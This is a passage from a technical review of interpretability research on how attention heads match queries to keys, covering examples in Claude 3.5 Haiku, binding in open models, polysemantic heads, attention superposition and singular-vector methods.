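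Negative scaling reverses a feature's effect on the attention score. Suppose a match contributes 3 of the 4 points in a score. Deleting the feature leaves a score of 1, but multiplying it by −1 leaves −2, so the head attends to the token even less. SAE features are normally zero or positive, so the model wouldn't produce such a key by itself. This kind of steering is good evidence that the feature can control the head's attention, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes on ordinary text.

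The experiment itself also raises the number of heads needed. When some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads that had ignored the name start attending to it, much like the backup name movers in the indirect object task. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

With a longer name, the same heads match several pairs of features. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, as in ordinary induction. Separately, "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query match the same kind of feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak.

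These weak cross terms rule out a simpler explanation, in which the heads compare the two positions along a single direction. In that case the strength of every pair would be a product $u_p v_q$ of one number for the query feature and one for the key feature. Label the two matches 1 and 2. Then

$$(u_1 v_2)(u_2 v_1) = (u_1 v_1)(u_2 v_2)$$

If both matches on the right are strong, the cross terms on the left can't both be weak. The table of interactions must therefore have rank at least 2. This rank describes only the feature pairs behind the attention on one prompt.

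### Choosing the right letter

The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options "(A) 1776", "(B) 1945" and "(C) 1865". The model answers "B". Here too, the earlier graph did not explain why the model chose that label.

Kamath and colleagues had suspected that the model first marks "1945" as correct and that a later query matches that mark. The feature pairs fit this idea. In a fairly small set of heads, "correct answer" features in the key raise the score by matching both the query-side bias and features in the query for needing a multiple-choice answer. These heads therefore favor correct answers on any prompt, and favor them more when the context requires a letter.

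To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" features on the tokens belonging to B. In two further experiments, they also raised them on the tokens belonging to A or to C. The model's answer shifted with the features, as the explanation predicts. The steering ran from the content of an option to the start of the next option's content, so it also covered the line break and the next label.

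Kamath and colleagues explained how the model uses the "correct answer" features for "1945", but only part of how it computes them. The graph suggests that these features combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with "end of World War 2" features from the question. Error nodes hide the inputs that cross between tokens, so the researchers couldn't trace this step any further.

One question about one war is a narrow basis for this account, but Anthropic later studied the same model on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly under normal conditions. The heads that select the answer attended more to the correct option. Pairing "correct answer" with "need a multiple-choice answer" also raised the score at such a head well above the average for 1,000 randomly chosen feature pairs. Anthropic asks readers to treat this work as preliminary.

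The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that no such mark could work in general. A token carries information only from the text before it, and sometimes that isn't enough to decide whether an option is right. If a question asks which of two hands would win at rock-paper-scissors, whether the first hand is correct depends on the second. If the question comes after the options, the model can't mark any of them while reading them.

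The post supports this with experiments on Llama 3 models. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8% when it came last. In three combinations of model and question type, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the right letter in both orders, and the top heads ranked the same by importance. The post concludes that the models choose the answer mainly through some mechanism other than a "correct answer" feature.

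The theoretical point is sound, but the experiments don't settle what happens when the question comes first. A list of heads doesn't show which query-key matches produce their attention, and the same head can attend to the same token through different matches, as Ge and colleagues found for the name movers. When the question comes last, a head could match its content directly against each option, then copy the letter as before. The post acknowledges that a "correct answer" circuit might use the same heads or act through indirect effects, which the analysis didn't measure. The experiments also used only Llama models, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may work differently.

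### Binding and lookback in open models

After a head has found "1945", the model still has to output "B", so it must track which letter goes with which year. This is an example of binding. Models also need binding to answer questions such as who loves pie in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Researchers have studied binding in open models, mostly by patching.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general pattern called a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to content (the payload) that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later token where that content is needed. A head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. If the two match, the OV circuit copies the payload to the later token. In induction,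 by contrast, the query comes from the repeated word itself, and only the key depends on copied information.

Prakash and colleagues studied short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and can't see what the other does. Each story is followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds. Suppose Bob fills his with beer, then Carla fills hers with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. They report that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. It uses the labels for Carla and her container to look up the label of the drink, "second", then uses that label to look up "coffee".

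To test the last lookup, they ran Llama 3 70B on a second story, in which Carla comes first and the drink in question is tea. They then copied the stream vector at the end of that prompt into the original run, where the correct answer is coffee. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer became "tea", because by then the vector contained the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which does not appear in the second story. At those layers, the vector must have contained something like "the first drink", which later heads used to fetch "beer" from the original text. Copying the vector did not change the keys and values at the drinks, so only the later heads' queries can explain the switch.

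A variant of the stories adds a sentence stating whether one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues tried to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the observed drink by copying in vectors from a story where the character can see. Copying only the vectors at this visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those at the later question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither was enough alone, but copying both together worked throughout. One would expect this if a query at the later tokens has to match a key at the visibility sentence, since replacing only one of them breaks the match.

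Each of these experiments used 80 stories, all of which the model answered correctly. The stories have two characters, so a character can only be first or second. Order alone works badly when there are more items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs in *Mixing Mechanisms*, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their examples, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. They copied the last token's stream vector from the donor run into the original run, at the point just before the model retrieves the answer. Each possible way of finding the answer then gives a different word.

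| What the query uses | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| Position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The person in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word (pie) | pie |
| Nothing from the donor | tea |

The models relied mostly on position at the start and end of a 20-item list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were neighbouring items, as though the position signal had blurred. There the models relied more on the other two methods, and how much they used each depended on word order. To answer "What does Ann love?", a head can look for a key at "pie" that contains "Ann". To answer "Who loves pie?", it can't look for a key at "Ann" that contains "pie", because "pie" comes later, so the model first has to find a pointer to "Ann" another way.

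Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that this pointer isn't just the answer itself. They used a donor whose answer, such as "cod", was missing from the original text. Patching at the layer before retrieval didn't make the model output "cod", presumably because the word the pointer referred to wasn't in the text. Patching one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, did make it output "cod".

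They then fitted a simple formula to the predictions of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, adding a bell curve around the patched position to a spike for each of the other two signals. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from spreading the prediction evenly over the list. The order labels that Prakash and colleagues found may therefore be only part of how models bind longer lists. With 10,000 tokens of filler text between the pairs, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item, and the signal based on the word in the question also weakened.

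Both studies replace large parts of the stream and mostly don't show which head made a match or which features it used. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* examines individual heads and locates binding information in low-rank query-key subspaces in two smaller models.

### Turning "small" into "large"

The third prompt is the French *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is '"), which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. Kamath and colleagues had guessed that some heads invert the meaning of what they copy, but they couldn't use the graph to confirm this or to explain why such heads would act here and not whenever the word "small" appears.

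The head loadings show that a limited set of heads carries these edges, so their OV circuits do map "small" to "large". The attention of these heads depends on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

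The mistakes fit the explanation. If the heads that invert the meaning no longer attend to "petit", other heads can still carry information about smallness to the end of the prompt, where it promotes words for small because it hasn't been inverted. The smaller effect of the adjective features is consistent with Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that the model mixes at least two mechanisms here.

Heads of this kind may be common. The LessWrong post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports that models of various sizes and designs have heads whose OV circuits map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south", and tests their function by removing them. That analysis starts from the OV matrix, so it identifies what a head would output if it attended to "hot", while the French example also gives a reason why the head attends where it does.

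### Judging whether a banana is yellow

In the fourth case, the prompt is "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

They traced "Yes" back to "correct answer" features and then to a feature for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" back to features for false statements about equalities and then to one for discordant statements. Both paths continued back to the word "banana", where the features were much the same and included generic noun features. The features that the heads copied from "banana" therefore didn't explain why the answers differed.

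What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carried the edge for "yellow", and a different set, the discordance heads, carried it for "red". Both sets attend from the colour word back to "banana", but the match between the colour and the fruit affects their scores in opposite ways.

| Colour in the prompt | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
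| Yellow | Raises it | Lowers it | Yes |
| Red | Lowers it | Raises it | No |

In both cases here, the answer depends on which heads attend to "banana", whereas in most of the earlier examples it depends on which token a head attends to. A concordance head's OV circuit turns the information at "banana" into "plausible property" features, while a discordance head's turns it into "discordant statement" features. The attention weights set how much of each is added to the residual stream. On this account, the model doesn't need a separate step to produce the word "yellow", because the link between bananas and yellow is in the weights that match the heads' queries to keys.

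The weights show the same pattern without any features. If $v$ is a unit-length eigenvector of $W_{QK}$ with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$v^\top W_{QK}\, v = \lambda$$

so a positive eigenvalue raises the score when the same direction is present on both sides, and a negative one lowers it. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues skew positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. This doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary, which affects so much else in QK attribution.

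To test the account, they changed the query that these heads read in the "yellow" prompt, adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. Moderate steering was enough to make the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No". Separately, scaling the output of a single head of either kind could flip the answer, and combining several heads made the effect stronger.

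Flipping "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than flipping "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement and that "Yes" requires a match on all of them, while one clear mismatch is enough for "No". Likewise, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone. But the model might instead be biased towards "No", or the outputs of the two kinds of head might differ in size.

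The same heads also seem to check sums. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", the query contains a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5. This feature raises the concordance heads' score on "5" and lowers the discordance heads' score. On "6", the effects are reversed. Kamath and colleagues again found no clear sign that the model first computed the sum and then compared it with 23. It may instead have recognised that 18 and 23 are five apart and checked whether the second number was 5. They describe attention patterns and feature pairs for the sums but no steering experiment, so the evidence is weaker than for the banana example. They also leave open how many kinds of property these heads can check and exactly what their OV circuits use.

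### Consistency heads in open models

Failing to find a computation is weak evidence that it didn't happen, especially in graphs with unexplained error. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence, from four small open models, of separate mechanisms for computing and checking. The models judged whether worked solutions to word problems, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", were valid. Some solutions had an error in the sum and others in the final answer.

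They found what they call consistency heads, which attend strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two are equal. Other heads attend when the digits differ. All the numbers were between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched and errors could appear only in the second. These heads resemble the concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they compare two numbers already in the text, while the Haiku heads relate a stated total to one of the numbers added.

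A check like this should miss an error that appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The smallest general-purpose model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, was right on only about 12% of such cases, even though all four models could compute the sums perfectly when asked. Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from a prompt where the two numbers disagreed. The model detected many more of the errors, and doing the same to six randomly chosen other heads didn't have the same effect.

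The checking heads are in the lower and middle layers, but a linear probe could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in higher layers. The model therefore seems to check the solution before it has the correct sum. To test this, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the stream vector from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to the stream in layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by around 81 points. Each case counted as correct only if the model rejected the wrong solution and accepted its error-free counterpart, so biasing the model towards "invalid" in general wouldn't have raised accuracy.

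Bertolazzi and colleagues found their circuits with a type of gradient approximation that can miss queries and keys, so the circuits may leave out some heads involved in checking. The repeated-error test and the patching of the six heads measure effects without that approximation.

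## Heads with several jobs and jobs shared between heads

Nearly all the explanations so far come from single prompts or from sets of prompts built to one pattern. An explanation can be correct for those prompts but wrong about what the head does in general. Multiple-choice questions are a tiny part of the text Claude 3.5 Haiku processes, so a head that picks out the right letter in one presumably does something else on other text. The head may be polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated jobs, or it may have one broader job that includes picking out the letter. It may also do part of a job that it shares with other heads.

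### Looking at a head across ordinary text

In May 2026, Anthropic released HeadVis, an interactive tool that Luger and colleagues built to examine a head over a large sample of text instead of one prompt. It shows the passages where the head attends most strongly and the tokens that most often act as queries and keys. It computes both QK attributions and OV attributions, which pair a feature at the attended token with a feature that the head writes. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public dashboards for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

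The tool works most smoothly on induction heads. In one passage of verse, an induction head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared before, so the head couldn't have been matching a repeated token. The attributions paired a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the OV circuit then promoted a copy of the token the head had attended to, in this case another line break.

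The same head also attends from a second "I'm" to whatever followed the first one. A description based only on tests with repeated tokens would be correct but too narrow. More generally, a query with some property matches keys that come after a token with that property, which can be a sound as well as a word. Other heads in the model do this for translations, opposites, or the first items of two lists. The usual induction score counts only exact token matches, so it is too low for all of these heads.

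### One head, three jobs

Anthropic first studied another head, in an early layer, as one of several that compute the width of a line by counting characters since the last line break. In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues found that this head does three things.

| Job | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | a line break | the previous line break |
| Years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Long words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

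The last two seem to be separate jobs, though both could be described as joining the pieces of something the tokenizer has split. To check whether they were separate, Luger and colleagues took the pairs of tokens for which the head wrote the most and plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which these varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, and most of the passages the researchers browsed fitted one of the three.

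The plots aren't proof, because vectors can differ in directions that don't affect the attention score. A stricter test would be to find weights for three separate heads, one per job, that together reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't run it.

Even in this clean case, the researchers can't say exactly when the head does its job. As described earlier, it handles years only up to 1986, and they don't explain the cut-off.

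Polysemantic heads seem to be common. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten SAE features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. They then checked one head in layer 10 without using the SAE. Removing it hurt predictions more than removing any other head in the layer, both when the model had to copy a digit from earlier in the text and when it had to continue the random-looking string at the end of a link.

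*Successor Heads* (2023) measured how much each job matters for one head in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The head is best known for turning an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". On randomly chosen text, this job accounted for 38.2% of the head's improvement to the model's predictions. Completing acronyms, copying, and predicting some later item in a sequence accounted for about a third. The remaining 28.7% fitted none of these descriptions.

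Heads look even less specialised in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026), which sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations. Excluding attention sinks, the median head put only 23% of its attention into its largest operation, and only one head put nearly all of its attention into a single operation. But the number of jobs a head has depends partly on how finely the jobs are divided. The twelve operations differ mostly in the key's position, such as one token back or 9 to 16 tokens back, and when Oskin merged them into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local.

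### One job that looks like several

The 90% estimate also has a weakness, because features that look unrelated can still serve one broad job. The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which copies the label of the right option in multiple-choice questions, may be an example. None of the passages where it attends most strongly is a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues found that it also operates in code that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, key-side features marked some content as relevant, query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the OV circuit copied the attended content. They describe the head's general job as helping the model repeat earlier context by identifying what the model is about to mention.

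The plots that separated the three jobs of the line-width head gave a single cloud here. But the features involved differ from one use to another, so the head could still have many jobs that merely follow the same template. Luger and colleagues therefore asked which features the head itself treats as alike. If $d_p$ is the direction of the "correct answer" feature and $d_q$ that of some other feature, they compared

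$$\cos(d_p,\; d_q) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \cos(W_K d_p,\; W_K d_q)$$

After multiplication by $W_K$, the features closest to "correct answer" were other features for relevant content. These features are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix brings them together. The same happened on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most strongly linked to a year feature were all about years.

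Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one job, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "content the model has marked as relevant" is so loose a description that one could apply it after the fact to almost any token a head attends to. A precise description would let a researcher check every passage for places where the head departs from it.

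McDougall and colleagues described a copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, which lowers the probability of a token that earlier components predict if that token has already appeared in the text. This improves predictions on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head lowers the probability of "love", which leaves more for "war". The same behavior looks like a defect on the indirect object task, where the repeated token is the correct name.

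To measure how much of the head this explains, they built a stripped version. It could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was currently predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the logit of the token it read. They then compared two distances from the intact model's predictions, one with the stripped head ($D_{\text{stripped}}$) and one with the head's direct effect replaced by its average ($D_{\text{removed}}$):

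$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

The figure was 95.2% with only the limit on reading and 81.1% with only the limit on writing. But the limit on reading is generous, since it still leaves 50 tokens to choose from in a passage of 1,000. McDougall and colleagues also say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a token. So they have explained what the head is for better than how its QK circuit weighs one candidate against another.

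### A job found only in part

The head that attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" in a text about Zambia is harder to explain. Its top tokens were mostly places, with some people and teams. Luger and colleagues first saw a hint of its rule in a basketball text, where it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In a sentence they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

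The rule is called same-set suppression because the head avoids attending between items that belong together. It held in nearly all of the test sentences about countries and cities described earlier, where a country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities is 0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign of this similarity.

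The Zambia text only partly fits the rule, since being the odd one out seems to raise the attention to "a" without accounting for most of it. The attention was 0.87 in the original text. It nearly vanished when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", and it fell to 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, even though they are just as foreign to Zambia as Ivory Coast is.

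The direction also differs, since the head attends *to* the place that doesn't fit in the test sentences and *from* it in the Zambia text. Luger and colleagues interpret both as narrow cases of something broader. Some of the ordinary passages the head responds to most strongly don't involve places at all, and in others it attends between places in a single region, with no odd one out.

### Why a head can do several jobs without superposition

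A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from polysemanticity, though people often treat the two as the same. Polysemanticity is the observed behavior of a neuron or head responding to unrelated things, and superposition is one possible explanation for it.

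When a neuron in an MLP has several jobs, it also shares them with other neurons. A neuron computes one number $a$ and writes $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. If it fires on both academic citations and Korean text, it writes in the same direction for both, and a later component can't distinguish them without input from other neurons. The meaning is therefore spread over several neurons, which Luger and colleagues point out is superposition by definition.

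A head writes $A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$ instead, and $W_{OV}$ can have a rank of 64 or 128. Say $d_1$ is the feature the head copies when it handles years and $d_2$ the one it copies when it handles line breaks. If

$$(W_{OV}\,d_1)^\top (W_{OV}\,d_2) = 0$$

then a later component that reads along $W_{OV}\,d_1$ picks up the year and nothing from the line break. The head has two jobs, and no other head is needed to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head works like this or whether superposition is also involved.

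*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) argues that heads such as the name movers contain several overlapping subfunctions, each along its own direction in the weights. But a head that only copies names also needs many directions, because there are many names, so having many directions doesn't show that a head has several jobs.

### Jobs shared between heads

Attention superposition, in which several heads share a job, would be a bigger problem for the methods in the earlier sections because they explain one head's score at a time. Suppose one head splits its attention equally between tokens A and B, a second splits its attention equally between B and C, and both copy the same information. Neither pattern singles out B, but their sum gives B a weight of 1 and A and C weights of 0.5 each. A QK attribution for the first head would explain why it attends to A as well as B, although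 its attention to A is only a by-product of the way the two heads together attend to B.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for this with the multi-token transcoders described earlier, in which each feature $f$ moves between positions along its own mixture of the real heads' patterns:

$$z^f_i = \sum_{j \le i}\Big(\sum_h c^f_h\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a^f_j$$

Here $a^f_j$ is the feature's activation at the key position, $c^f_h$ is the fixed weight the feature gives to head $h$, and $z^f_i$ is what arrives at the query position. With 100,000 features in an 18-layer model, many of the resulting patterns were easy to read. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

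They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often linked unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues call this a moderate update towards attention superposition, and ask readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

In a related experiment, they trained SAEs on the value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error, which suggests that heads share information across layers too.

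A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, wrote that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. The two statements are compatible, because a gap like the one Jermyn and colleagues measured could arise even if every head were interpretable on its own. If four induction heads each visibly copy the same word, a feature tied to one head will miss three quarters of the copying, and the transcoder will need extra features to make up for it. Luger and colleagues want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are examined together. They exclude the line-breaking heads because each makes sense by itself.

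Two other results from language models have the same limitation, because they show that heads share work but not that the work is undetectable in each head on its own. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found that about 25% of the attention units they learned were spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that attention to recent tokens was shared across most heads of one layer in a small model.

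Models trained on artificial data provide the strongest evidence that heads can share a computation in ways that are hard to see by examining each head alone. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* used sequences for which the right computation is known in advance. That computation involves several independent updates, and nothing forced the model to assign one to each head. Some heads specialised, while others combined to carry out one update or contributed to several. Individual heads could look uninterpretable even when their combined output matched the theoretical prediction precisely. It is still unknown whether this happens often in large language models.

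### When the right unit is still hard to describe

Suppose researchers could undo all of this and isolate a single job. They might still be unable to say briefly what it is. If the QK circuit had a rank of 1, the score would be a single product,

$$s_{ij} = (u^\top x_i)(v^\top x_j)$$

and two lists would describe it, one of the features that raise $u^\top x_i$ and one of those that raise $v^\top x_j$. With 128 dimensions the score is a sum of 128 such products. Worse, the sum has no unique set of parts, because for any invertible matrix $M$

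$$q_i^\top k_j = (M q_i)^\top (M^{-\top} k_j)$$

One can therefore mix the coordinates of the queries and keys freely without changing any attention score, so a label for any one coordinate would be arbitrary.

A high-rank query-key computation can still have a short description. Exact induction needs many dimensions to tell thousands of tokens apart, but the rule "find the token that came after this one last time" describes every match. A high-rank computation is hard to describe when its many matches share no such rule, or only one as vague as "relevant content".

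Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns of real heads from rank-1 pieces, each pairing one learned query feature with one learned key feature. They struggled to get a close match while keeping the number of active pieces well below the head's dimension. About a thousand induction features, including one for surnames and one for compass directions, accounted for nearly all the benefit, and adding more features hardly helped. The researchers suspect that no reasonable number of rank-1 pieces would be enough, though they can't rule out a fault in their training setup. In experiments by He and colleagues, performance also dropped when the attention units had fewer query-key dimensions, especially when they had fewer than the original heads.

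Luger and colleagues think most jobs may need a rank of only 2 to 6, and researchers have already interpreted some features in that range. They think other jobs may need nearly all of a head's dimensions, and they would like to see one such high-rank case fully explained, with a description that holds across ordinary text. The answer-selection head is a candidate, but they say they are far from a complete account of it and don't know whether it shares its job with other heads.

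## Reading a head's matching directions from its weights and activations

QK attribution depends on a trained dictionary of features. Other methods need no dictionary and instead look for the directions a head matches by analyzing its weights, or the queries and keys it computes. An attention score can be split into parts in more than one way, so each method needs an extra rule for choosing the split.

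### Singular vectors

The simplest rule is to make the parts perpendicular. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra, writes the query-key matrix as

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The $u_k$ are query-side directions in the residual stream, all at right angles to one another, and the $v_k$ are key-side directions, also at right angles to one another. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive numbers in decreasing order. A head of size 64 has at most 64 such pairs. Remixing the head's coordinates leaves $W_{QK}$ as it was, so it leaves these directions alone too. (If two singular values are equal, their directions aren't unique.) The score becomes

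$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

A term is large only if the query position contains $u_k$ and the key position contains $v_k$. If the model's features align with these directions, each term corresponds to one matched pair of features.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used this decomposition in *Talking Heads* to find connections between heads in GPT-2, and recovered the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit from the weights alone. Franco and Crovella (2024) found in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that the directions that matter depend on the input, so finding them also requires running the model. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, they could usually explain a score with 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often with two or three.

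That count is low because the method discards as noise the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. For example, if the terms are 6, 5, −5 and −4, the score is 2. The last three terms add up to −4, so they count as noise and only the 6 counts as signal, even though all four terms are large.

### Why they might line up with features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for reasons to expect a head's singular vectors to match features. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, along with a head that had to attend whenever the query contained feature $w_0$ and the key contained feature $w_1$. After training, the head had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors were $w_0$ and $w_1$.

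Intuitively, $W_{QK}w_1$ must point towards $w_0$ and not towards other features, while $W_{QK}^\top w_0$ must point towards $w_1$. Applying $W_{QK}$ and then $W_{QK}^\top$ to $w_1$ therefore gives a multiple of $w_1$, which makes $w_1$ a right singular vector of $W_{QK}$.

They also proved a more exact version. If the features are fixed and the head has to match query feature $x_1$ with key feature $y_1$, the best weights are

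$$W_{QK}^{*} = \alpha\,(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1)^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the query-side and key-side features spread over the available directions. So the singular vectors are not quite the features themselves. They are the best directions for *detecting* those features, and they lean away from other features that could cause false alarms. If the features spread evenly in all directions, the two coincide. If the spread is within 5% of even on both sides, the proof guarantees an angle of less than about 15 degrees. At 10% the guarantee weakens to about 52 degrees.

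### The objection from orthogonality

Unlike features, singular vectors have to be perpendicular to each other. A model with more features than dimensions can't make all its features perpendicular, even if that would help.

Suppose a head matches feature $a$ with itself and feature $b$ with itself, equally strongly, and the two features are 60 degrees apart. The singular vectors are then the directions of $a+b$ and $a-b$, with singular values of 1.5 and 0.5. When both positions contain $a$, the score (before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) is 1.25. The $a+b$ term supplies 1.125 of that, or 90%, even though its direction is a blend of two features. The Gemma 2 2B head described earlier, which contrasted legal terms with structured data, could likewise have one singular direction for the contrast and none for either feature alone.

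Franco, Loughridge and Crovella reply that training can move the features as well as the weights. In their toy model, the features the head used became perpendicular to the rest. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 matched pairs lined up with singular vectors. They proved, for a simple case, that a penalty on overlap between features pushes a second pair to be perpendicular to the first.

It's unclear how far this carries over to real models. The toy has one head, whereas many heads in a language model read the same stream and may need different features to be perpendicular. When the toy head had more pairs to match than dimensions, the least important pairs shared its smallest singular direction, where it could confuse them. Alignment also failed for rare features. In one experiment, all four pairs aligned when each feature appeared in at least 7.4% of tokens, but only one did at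 2%. Most features in a large dictionary are far rarer than that, although language models also train on far more text.

They also followed 12 heads of a real model, Pythia-160M, over the course of training, using one IOI prompt. On average, the heads' preference for the attended token came to depend on fewer singular directions. They measured this partly by the absolute sizes of the terms, which avoids the problem with cancelling terms. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the concentration disappeared. The largest terms often came from directions with the smallest singular values, so a few dominant directions in the weights can't explain the result.

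This is decent evidence that singular directions are special for these heads. But as the 60-degree example shows, a score can be concentrated in one term without that term representing one feature. The paper doesn't directly examine features in real models, and it concedes that some singular vectors may instead follow directions that many features share.

### Tracing the causes of an attention weight

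*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) uses singular vectors to trace circuits, in a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends from one token to another, ACC looks for a small set of earlier components and a small set of directions such that the head wouldn't have attended there if those components hadn't written along those directions.

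The softmax makes this hard to calculate, so ACC uses a linear stand-in. Franco and Crovella, in the accompanying poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, define relative attention as a key's score minus the average score of the other keys:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \ne j} s_{im}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. If a token gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is always positive. But a token can also have positive relative attention when it gets less than an equal share. With scores of 2, 3 and −10, for example, the first token has a relative attention of 5.5 but a weight of 0.27, which is below the equal share of a third. A method that removes signals until relative attention reaches zero will therefore remove more than it needs to and report components that didn't matter.

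Using ACC, Franco and Crovella also found what they call control signals, which produce attention sinks. Some of the singular vectors behind these signals are nearly identical in several heads.

ACC++, the 2026 version by Franco and colleagues, works with the real attention weight instead. On the query side it has four steps:

1. Choose a head, a query position $i$ and a key position $j$ that it attends to.
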